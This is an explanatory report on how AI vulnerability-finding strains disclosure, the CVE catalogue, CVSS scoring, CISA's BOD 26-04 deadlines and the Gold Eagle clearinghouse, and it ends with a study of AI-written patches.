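Some of the 1,000 may not be real flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, said in an August talk that even the best models are wrong in a quarter to a third of their reports, according to Samuel (2026) in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*. At that rate, the students would have between 670 and 750 real flaws. Anthropic has a much better record. Its dashboard shows that outside security firms had checked 6,376 of its models' findings by November 2 and judged 94.2% to be real (Anthropic, 2026). That figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and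 flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The quality of reports to kernel maintainers also depends on who sends them, and not everyone pays a security firm to check theirs first.

Real flaws may also be less serious than the model estimated. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anscombe's account gives no severity figures for the flaws the students found.

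Duplicates are a particular problem in the kernel because so many people are searching it. About a third of the flaws in OpenAI's November run were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Kroah-Hartman said very similar reports often arrive at almost the same time. He suspects chatbots pass one user's discovery to others who ask similar questions. A simpler explanation is that people are running similar models on the same code. NOVA's match rate with public records was only 0.6%, probably in part because few people examine most small packages.

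### Rust rewrites in which bugs remained

Shoshitaishvili also complicated Weston's case for memory-safe languages. He described attempts to rewrite critical C and C++ libraries in Rust and reported that the bugs had not disappeared, according to Forrester (2026). (A library is a collection of code that other programs use, so one flaw in it can affect all of them.)

Forrester presents this as a contradiction between the two keynotes, but that depends on what kind of bugs remained, which Forrester does not report. Memory errors in the rewritten libraries, outside the sections marked as unsafe, would be a serious problem for Rust, while logic errors would be much less surprising. Suppose the hospital's archive saves each scan under a filename chosen by the sender, who can pick a name that places the file in another folder. A programmer who faithfully translates the archive into Rust will translate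 this mistake too. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes, for example when the programmer misunderstands why the old code handled some unusual input in a strange way.

NOVA's results suggest that software rewritten in a memory-safe language would still have plenty of flaws. More than 12,000 of its findings were in projects written in languages other than C and C++, most of which manage memory automatically. Those projects had few memory errors but many flaws in access control and in the handling of filenames and commands. A company therefore can't treat a Rust rewrite as proof that its software is secure, though this is no reason to keep writing in C.

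The result also counts more against rewriting whole codebases than against using Rust. Google got its good results in Android mainly by using Rust for new code. Kroah-Hartman similarly wants more new kernel drivers written in Rust while the existing C code stays in place, according to LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now*.

### The reporting limit

The students eventually found flaws faster than they could report them. Each report included detailed research into the flaw and a proposed fix, so writing one took much longer than forwarding the model's output. If each report took four hours, 1,000 of them would take one person about two years of full-time work.

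They could have sent shorter reports, but that would have shifted the work to the maintainers. The kernel was already approaching 2,000 catalogued flaws per release, and Tom's Hardware quotes its maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Kroah-Hartman's team asks for a patch with each report, partly to filter out false reports, since someone who has to write a fix is more likely to notice if the flaw isn't real.

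Anthropic has run into the same limit despite having far more money. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 1,862 of them after this review and 3,225 without it, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight.

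AI can do some of the writing, as it did in OpenAI's kernel run, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each patch. The unreported flaws are also a risk, because anyone who stole the students' list would have hundreds of ways to attack Linux that its maintainers might not know about.

### Is coordinated disclosure broken?

The team thinks coordinated disclosure was broken before AI increased the volume of disclosures, because disclosing a flaw often creates more risk for users who have not installed the fix. In Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that attackers linked to China exploited flaws within 24 hours of a working proof of concept becoming available. Dataminr, another company, found that the median time to install a patch had risen from 32 days to 43. Publishing a flaw can therefore expose users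 for weeks to an attack that nobody was making before.

In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) also concludes that the usual cycle of discovery, disclosure, patching and installation is out of date because it was designed for slower attackers. He puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven days in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attacks now tend to begin before the patch is out.

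The negative number complicates the team's argument. If attackers were already using a flaw before its disclosure, disclosure did not create the risk, and a faster report would have helped. The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are a tiny share of the total.

A better defence of coordinated disclosure is that the danger the team describes comes mostly from publication, which happens after the private report. Any fix to open-source software eventually becomes public, whether or not the finder first wrote to the maintainer. If finders stopped reporting privately, they would have to either publish at once, which would give attackers the flaw before a patch exists, or keep quiet, which would leave it open for the next person who runs a similar search. Both seem worse than private reporting for the hospital with the letter archive.

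Private reporting also still works when the number of reports is manageable. Project Zero gives makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. When it reported flaws in Google's Pixel 10 phone, the Android team patched them in 71 days, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. This is a favourable case because both teams are part of Google. But FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* describes a smaller AI system that found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36, or 58% of the total, compared with about 12% for Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's newer reports have had less time to produce patches, but the difference is large enough to suggest that volume is a bigger problem than private reporting itself.

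The strongest objection to a long private period is that secrecy does little good if others will soon find the same flaw. This seems to be happening in the Linux kernel. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers found with AI's help and that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. An AI system had independently reported the same flaw days before the contest the researchers were preparing for. A criminal could have found it just as easily, so waiting 90 days to fix such a flaw would be reckless.

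Most software gets less attention than the kernel. Few of the flaws NOVA found had appeared in public records, and most of those that had were published two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. This comparison misses private findings, so the true overlap is higher by an unknown amount. Still, it seems sensible to set shorter deadlines for software that many people are searching and to give the maintainers of obscure packages more time.

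Finders can also prove that they knew about a flaw without revealing it. Anthropic publishes digital fingerprints on its dashboard for findings it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from its fingerprint, but when the details come out later, anyone can check them against it to confirm that Anthropic already had the finding when the fingerprint appeared. The date shown beside the fingerprint comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the fingerprint itself, so outsiders have to take the date on trust.

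## The CVE catalogue and severity scores under strain

Most defenders will not hear of a flaw until it has an entry in the CVE catalogue. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs the catalogue, and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, sponsors it. Several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities assign most of the identifiers, each for its own set of products. Microsoft, for example, numbers the flaws in Windows. If the small firm behind the hospital's letter archive is not an authority, the finder has to ask another authority for an identifier. The programme has a "last resort" authority for flaws that no other authority covers.

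A CVE entry needs only an identifier, a description and one public reference, according to Madden's *Understanding Your Vulnerability Data*. A hospital also wants to know how severe the flaw is and how to fix it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, has traditionally added those details. CISA adds others through its Vulnrichment project.

The process slows down most at the NVD. A funding lapse left it with a large backlog of unanalysed entries, according to Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*. NIST now adds details only for certain classes of flaw, such as those already being exploited or found in software on US government networks. A flaw in the letter archive could get an identifier without any of these details.

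AI has added to this problem but did not start it. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first quarter of 2026, before the alarm over Mythos, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier. That is only slightly faster than the earlier growth, so the NVD was already struggling with a fairly steady rise before the AI surge.

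### What Black Hat made of the CVE Program

Eric Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, found that the CVE Program was probably the most common theme of the sessions he attended. Some speakers thought the programme could grow as it had when fuzzers became popular and people suddenly found many more bugs. Others thought AI reports were a different kind of problem, because a model may invent a flaw or describe a real one badly. The programme was also short of analysts, and it had nearly lost its funding, which left people mistrustful. CISA had responded to doubts about the programme's leadership by claiming the role for itself, as Nick Andersen, now its acting director, did in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*.

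The comparison with fuzzing is reassuring about the volume of reports but less so about their quality, because many AI reports are harder to confirm than a crash found by fuzzing. Assigning more CVE identifiers will not help much if a large share of the reports are wrong.

On August 5, the day of Weston's keynote, the CVE Program's board discussed the practice of putting several flaws into one record. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), a numbering authority had defended this as more efficient because the volume of flaws was rising. Board members objected that security tools need to identify each flaw separately. If one record covers three flaws in the letter archive and the first patch fixes two, a tool that tracks records can mark the archive as safe or unsafe, but either would be misleading. The board decided to add a note to such records for now and to find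 out how common they are. Bundling also makes the catalogue's totals a less reliable count of flaws.

The board also discussed a pilot in which AI companies and other organisations able to find flaws on a large scale would become numbering authorities, following the existing rules and meeting some additional expectations. This could take work off other authorities, but two weeks later, members were still discussing who gets credit and what happens when two organisations find the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19 record that those questions went to a small group, which could recommend adjustments or conclude that no change was needed.

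On September 22, CISA published a framework for what it calls the programme's "quality era". Its four dimensions, according to Mascellino, are governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of the records. Possible measures include how often authorities correct records after publishing them, but CISA set no targets or deadlines. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response and sat on the CVE board, announced her departure in October.

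A week after the conference, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST had asked the public how to modernise the NVD for AI-driven research. One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. By early December, the changes since Black Hat were mostly plans, consultations and a pilot.

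### How a CVSS score is built

Defenders use the severity score more than any other detail. In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack depends on unusual conditions, whether it requires an account, and whether another person has to act, such as by opening a file. Three concern whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability). The eighth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

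Each answer has a fixed weight. If the damage does not spread, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × conditions × account × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The flaw in the letter archive has the most severe rating on every question in both formulas. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Each kind of damage has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a clerk has to open the letter, the last exploitability weight falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8.

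FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, chose its formula to approximate experts' judgements of severity. The score therefore has no unit, so a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 4. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with 270 groups of answers that experts had ranked.

CVSS 4.0 calls the base score CVSS-B. CVSS-BTE adds threat, which is whether a working exploit exists or attackers are using one, and environment, which is how a particular organisation has set up the software and how much it would lose in an attack. These additions bring the score closer to actual risk, but Calpouzos observed that nearly everyone uses the base score as if it already measured risk.

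There are practical reasons for this. A flaw with no exploit today may have one tomorrow, and few organisations can search criminal forums for exploits. Calpouzos adds that AI may make the threat information pointless, since getting a model to write an exploit is "almost trivial". That is too strong as a general claim, since Mythos exploited few of ExploitGym's flaws with the standard defences switched on. Each organisation also has to describe its own environment, rather than look it up.

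### A 9.8 that can wait and a 7.5 that cannot

Suppose the hospital has two unpatched flaws. The one with a base score of 9.8 is in a copy of the letter archive on a training computer that has no network connection and holds only invented letters. The other is in the hospital's website, where anyone on the internet can read patients' letters without logging in but cannot change or delete them. Its base score is 7.5 because two of the three kinds of damage count as zero.

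Version 3.1 lets the hospital adjust both scores. An attacker would have to touch the training computer, so the weight for network access falls from 0.85 to 0.2. The hospital also rates the machine's data and availability as unimportant, which halves the three damage weights. Together, these changes lower the score from 9.8 to 5.0. For the website, the hospital rates confidentiality as highly important, which multiplies that weight by 1.5 and raises the score from 7.5 to 9.3.

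Threat information alone would not have corrected the order. In CVSS version 3.1, recording that no exploit exists reduces a score by only 9%, so the flaw on the training computer would still score 9.0 and count as critical. Correcting the order depends on information about the environment, which the hospital would have to work out for each flaw on each machine.

### Should attributes replace the score?

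On the conference's opening panel, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws that AI was finding, according to WeLiveSecurity. Anscombe agreed on that point. Andersen had described the idea in June, saying he wanted agencies to focus less on the number of known flaws and more on what would happen if hackers exploited them (Defense One's *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (2026)).

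Calpouzos also heard Andersen suggest on a panel that scoring flaws at all might be a lost cause. Defenders could instead look at a flaw's attributes and act on the ones that matter most to them. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because CVSS already rates attributes before combining them into one number. Without the combined number, a high rating for damage could no longer hide the fact that nobody can reach the machine.

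The case for a single severity score rests partly on having an independent party supply it. WatchGuard, a security company, argues that makers may have an incentive to play down a flaw and researchers to exaggerate it, so an independent score helps balance the two. This is a good argument for independent analysis, but it applies equally to a flaw's attributes, since the maker and the finder may also disagree about whether attackers can automate an exploit.

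A better argument is that people can write a number into a rule. The payment-card industry's security standard sets repair deadlines by CVSS score, according to the University of Michigan's *Vulnerability Remediation*. Texas Woman's University's *Vulnerability Remediation* gives staff one week to fix flaws that score 9.0 or more and two weeks for those from 7.0 to 8.9. An auditor can check whether staff followed such a rule, and a small hospital can apply it without employing an analyst. A number also lets two organisations that share a supplier compare flaws without first agreeing on what matters.

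But if these deadlines were applied to base scores, the hospital would have to patch its training computer a week before its website. The rule is easy to check because it leaves out what the hospital knows about its own machines. A rule based on a few clearly defined attributes can be just as easy to check, and CISA had written one two months before Black Hat.

### BOD 26-04: four questions and a deadline

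A binding operational directive is an order that US federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA had set deadlines in several ways before. An older CISA guide recommended fixing critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days. A 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and required agencies to fix them. By the following year, CISA (2022) was recommending a method called SSVC, which replaces the severity score with a decision tree.

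CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on June 10, makes a version of that tree compulsory. CISA gives AI as one reason, since attackers' use of it may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The stated aim is to deal quickly with high-risk flaws "while deferring action against low-risk vulnerabilities". Agencies have to answer four questions:

- **Exposure:** Can outsiders reach the machine through a public network such as the internet?
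- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automation:** Can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

The deadlines do not depend on the CVSS score. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to the following deadlines. "Total control" also covers flaws that reveal all the information on a system.

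| Factors that apply | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Known exploitation alone | 14 days |
| Automation with total control | 60 days |
| Exposure alone, or automation alone | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next major system upgrade |

If a flaw in the three-day group is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, because patching does not remove an intruder.

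If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, it would have to follow these rules. Attackers can automate exploitation of the archive flaw on the training computer and gain total control, so the hospital would have 60 days to fix it. The website flaw is exposed and easy to automate but gives only partial control, as long as it reveals the letters and not everything else on the server. The hospital would have 14 days to fix that flaw, or three once it was in the KEV catalogue. The tree therefore puts the two flaws in the same order as the adjusted CVSS scores. The hospital has to answer only the question about exposure, and CISA is supposed to answer the other three.

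The tree is cruder in one respect, because none of its questions cover what the machine is for. A website that showed only the canteen menu would get the same deadline as the one with patients' letters. The tree also does not rank flaws within a group, so an agency with 200 flaws to fix within three days needs another way to choose where to start, and a CVSS score could still help with that.

### The one per cent

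CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that only 1% of flaws at federal agencies needed a patch within three days, and that more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*). Paubox attributes the figures to CISA's analysis of one large agency. If that is right, the share needing a patch within three days could be much larger at an agency with more internet-facing systems.

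The share could also grow. Many of the flaws that AI finds allow remote code execution, which often gives total control. On an exposed machine, such a flaw already has two of the four factors, and an automatable exploit adds the third. If AI makes automated exploits easy to produce, flaws will move from the 14-day group to the three-day group even if the total number of flaws stays the same.

Agencies also need data that may not exist. CISA writes in the directive that it publishes answers to its three questions for every CVE identifier. But *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* (Garrity) found answers on automation and impact for only 45.8% of them when the directive came out. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) adds that few if any commercial scanning tools could use such a decision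 tree at the time, though NIST had promised to add CISA's data to the NVD within a week. The KEV question has a similar weakness, because a flaw that criminals are using counts as unexploited until CISA lists it. Garrity says this can take days, months or years.

Butera was confident that agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and said CISA had avoided a 24-hour one for that reason. The three days are calendar days, so if a flaw is published on a Friday, most of the time falls on the weekend. Agencies can get an extension by disconnecting the system until they can update it, according to Risky Bulletin. Even so, the target is ambitious. Paubox reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

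### Results before the deadlines take effect

The directive gave agencies 180 days to prepare, so its deadlines become binding on December 7, 2026. There is no compliance record yet to judge them by. But CISA has used three-day deadlines in the KEV catalogue since before the directive. The security company runZero counted 31 flaws with such a deadline in June.

Two entries from August, both for flaws that attackers were using, got different deadlines under the tree, though the 2021 directive would have treated them alike. Agencies had three days to fix a flaw in NetScaler, a product that companies use for remote access. ComplianceHub says it let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The other flaw, which dates from 2015 and is useful only to someone already on the machine, had a two-week deadline.

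In October, CISA gave federal agencies until a Thursday to fix flaws in PHP that could let hackers take over web servers without a password. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order that Tuesday, when it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded. These cases show that CISA can set short deadlines, but not that agencies meet them.

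An earlier directive gives some reason for doubt. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services. The law requires agencies to comply with these directives, but the inspector general responsible for CISA found that CISA has no power to enforce them. Cloud providers may have a stronger incentive to comply. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring them to adopt matching rules by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026), and a provider that ignores the rules presumably risks losing federal customers.

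## Gold Eagle: the US government's clearinghouse for flaws

BOD 26-04 sets deadlines for federal agencies to install patches, but someone has to write those patches first, and the directive doesn't cover most hospitals, banks and power companies. A second federal effort, Gold Eagle, is meant to help with both problems. It originated in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

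The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software to avoid duplicate work, look for flaws itself, check that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

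The same order directed officials to look for existing grant money for developers of AI tools that detect flaws and to expand a hiring route for government cybersecurity specialists, but it included no funding for writing patches.

The deadline was July 2. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. It credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies with building the system but did not name them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

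Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it can tell a private hospital about a patch but cannot make the hospital install it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three kinds of participant: companies that use AI models to test software, software makers that write the patches, and infrastructure operators that install them. The law firm found no sign of what, if anything, the makers or operators would have to commit to.

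The White House promised to use "frontier AI capabilities", meaning the most advanced models, but did not say which ones. Gold Eagle could presumably get its models through a voluntary arrangement set up elsewhere in the order, though the order does not connect the two. Under that arrangement, developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

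### The path of a report

Suppose a security firm runs an AI scanner on the hospital's letter archive and gets 40 suspected flaws. The firm would normally write to the small company that sells the archive. If the company doesn't answer, or if a dozen other makers use the same faulty code, the firm may want a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University already does this work with CISA's sponsorship. Anyone can report a flaw through its online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), with or without an account, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE*.

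*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarises CISA's August 14 announcement. Gold Eagle is software that takes in large numbers of AI-assisted reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. If ten of the firm's 40 findings are false and five match earlier reports, 25 remain. CERT/CC can then contact the archive's maker, which still has to write the patches.

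Gold Eagle is also meant to send software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators confirmed findings, with advice on what to fix first. The hospital might benefit directly from this, for example by learning that it should take the archive off the internet until a patch is ready.

Official descriptions differ on which system receives reports first. The White House had said that reports would enter through VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, likewise told the outlet that VINCE would take in the reports and use AI to rank them for CERT/CC. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that CISA calls Gold Eagle an additional channel and tells finders to "continue to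 use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. Bulk AI findings should apparently go to Gold Eagle and ordinary reports to VINCE. It is less clear where someone who finds a single flaw with a chatbot's help should report it.

It is also unclear how the software decides that a flaw is real. Replaying a proof of concept, as NOVA did, would require a working copy of the archive program. Having a model read the report would take much less work, but the model might accept a well-written false report.

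CISA says Gold Eagle supplements the disclosure programmes that companies and open-source projects already run. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published advice for software makers on setting up such programmes, according to Inside Privacy (2026). This suggests that the agencies don't expect reports to go to the government first. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, doubts that anyone will report flaws to Gold Eagle first, but thinks people will use it when a flaw needs national coordination.

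### The officials at Black Hat

Gold Eagle was three weeks old when officials discussed the backlog of unfixed flaws on a Black Hat panel on August 5. Michael Duffy called the backlog a record and attributed it to discovery on a scale the government had never seen. Jonathon Ellison, director of national resilience at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expected AI to greatly improve threat detection eventually, but warned of "a really, really rocky road" until then. He blamed the backlog on years of underinvestment in cybersecurity, E&E News reported.

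If Ellison is right, AI has mostly revealed the need for repairs that software makers and their customers put off for years, and somebody now has to pay for them. Gold Eagle provides little new money to do so. The White House said it would rely on the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the executive order depends on the funds Congress has made available.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) that the government also has too few people who can judge which flaws are the most dangerous, and should find flexible ways to bring in experts from companies. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a veteran of vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks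 or months for human review. The software could shorten that wait by discarding bad reports, but it could also lengthen it by making bulk submission easier.

### Would better coordination produce more patches?

Shortly before the launch, a commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse might work like a committee, collecting information and holding meetings but stalling "when it gets to the hard part". Moussouris was more hopeful. She said a clearinghouse would have real value if the government ran it well and it checked findings before they reached maintainers, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected.

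Figures from the Linux kernel give a rough idea of how much work this might save. Greg Kroah-Hartman estimated that up to a third of AI reports are wrong, and about a third of the flaws in OpenAI's November run were already under public discussion. If a maintainer receives 90 reports, a perfect filter at those rates would remove 30 false ones and then 20 duplicates. The maintainer would have 40 reports to read instead of 90, but would still have 40 flaws to fix.

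The saving applies only to reports that pass through Gold Eagle. Moussouris pointed out that researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. She thought Gold Eagle could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Lorenc considered the worry about false reports "a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Lorenc's view fits Anthropic's results better than Kroah-Hartman's, so a filter probably helps most with reports from people with less money to spend on checking.

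Checking reports also does not seem to get most of them fixed. According to Anthropic's figures, 1,862 flaws had passed an outside review, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws by November. Even if all the patched flaws were among those reviewed, about two-thirds of the reviewed flaws were still open. Some of the reports were recent, and a maintainer may reasonably leave a minor flaw for later, but false reports cannot explain why these reviewed flaws remained open.

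Gold Eagle could do more by providing labour and information that maintainers lack. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that participating experts could help open-source developers understand and repair flaws. The clearinghouse could also tell users about patches that other users have written for versions the developers no longer support. The government knows things about foreign spies and criminal gangs that maintainers don't, so it could tell a maintainer which of 40 flaws attackers are likely to use. All of this depends on choosing a small number of important programs. Moussouris's advice was "Don't boil the ocean", since one organisation can handle far fewer programs than the country's critical infrastructure uses.

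### Keeping unfixed flaws in one place

A database of unpatched flaws is valuable to a criminal or a foreign government. Moussouris called it "a juicy target", because a single break-in could expose flaws in many makers' products. VINCE already held such reports, as do the makers' own records, so the danger is not new, but Gold Eagle could make the collection much larger.

The number of unpatched flaws in Gold Eagle's database depends on how fast reports arrive and how long they stay open. If Gold Eagle accepted 100 real flaws a day and each took 60 days to patch, it would hold about 6,000 unpatched flaws at any time. If a shortage of analysts added another 60 days, it would hold about 12,000. Hiring more analysts would therefore make the database less attractive to thieves, as would refusing minor flaws that need no national coordination.

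The Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommends strict access controls, continuous monitoring and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even those from inside the network. Storing less would also help. For example, CERT/CC may not need to keep a working exploit once the maker has it. But CERT/CC could not replace the reports with digital fingerprints like the ones Anthropic publishes, because two people who describe the same flaw in different words would produce different fingerprints, and the software would miss the duplicate.

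Companies deciding whether to hand over unfixed flaws are likely to consider recent cyber incidents at the Treasury, the lead department. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November that intruders or a fault had affected systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Bracken's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reported that bank regulators had to answer lawmakers' questions on December 1 after the breach of a Treasury system. These incidents don't mean that anyone reached Gold Eagle's reports, and Carnegie Mellon, not the Treasury, runs VINCE.

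They may also wonder what the government will do with the flaws. The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and the order does not say whether the agency may use a flaw from the clearinghouse before the maker has fixed it. According to Mayer Brown, it is also unclear how long participants would keep findings among themselves before telling everyone else.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to any state-run clearinghouse. It argues that deconflicting scans would give the state more insight into companies' AI models, and it prefers decentralised disclosure under common norms, citing Project Glasswing as an example. Spreading reports among many organisations avoids a single target, but Glasswing is limited evidence that this approach gets flaws fixed, since its best-known figure counts only flaws found.

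### Who is in charge?

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. In other accounts, the departments run it jointly. CISA says it is helping to run the clearinghouse, and it has a large part in the daily work because it sponsors VINCE.

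The Treasury has some claim to the role because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris replied that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and makers have built over decades with CERT/CC and CISA but not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, said that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws and that the administration should restaff the agency instead of recreating its work elsewhere. He also thinks companies are already handling the problem well without the government, though his job gives him a commercial interest in that view.

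If the archive flaw waited in the system for two months and a criminal used it to break into the hospital, it would be hard to say who owed the hospital an explanation. The Treasury leads the programme, CISA sponsors the platform, Carnegie Mellon's analysts handle the case, and the archive's maker has to write the patch. Any of them might have prevented the break-in by acting sooner. The order states that it creates no enforceable rights, so the hospital could not sue the government under it. The leadership may also change, since the White House was reorganising its cybersecurity structure in late November.

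Companies that submit flaws also face a legal risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer who warned that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's role may add to the worry, because the department includes one of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Shane Barney, a former government security chief now at Keeper Security, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies could hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet, and that the law should protect companies that report them. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but as of early September it was due to expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies unsure of their protection to ask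 a lawyer, which a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to do.

Finders can also choose from several private schemes. IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Lorenc's company has Athena. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Until then, several coordinators could separately report the same flaw to the same maintainer, duplication that Gold Eagle is supposed to reduce.

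In response to the concern about volume, CISA says it will "adapt and create new tooling" around VINCE. It also recommends that organisations automate their own prioritisation wherever they can, but neither step adds people to write patches.

The White House's launch announcement gave no figures for reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed. A month later, Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful measure would be the time from receiving a report to a patch, compared with the time for similar flaws reported directly to the product's maker. A count of reports received would rise with the number of AI scans even if Gold Eagle got nothing fixed.

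## 1Password's study: do AI-written patches work?

Better coordination of vulnerability reports only helps if the patches work. At Black Hat, Keith Hoodlet's research group at 1Password, the password manager company, presented a test of how often AI models can write a working patch. Few vendors at the conference were working on this problem. Forrester found that many companies in the trade hall helped customers decide what to fix, while those that checked whether a fix had worked were more often start-ups.

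In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in open-source software. The flaws became public between late March and mid-May, so the models probably hadn't seen the official fixes in training. One was Copy Fail, which gives an ordinary user of a Linux machine powers they should not have, and another let attackers out of Chrome's sandbox. The other four let attackers run code through the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming toolkit Spring AI or Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The researchers chose flaws whose fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, so the results don't apply to the many flaws that need only one new line.

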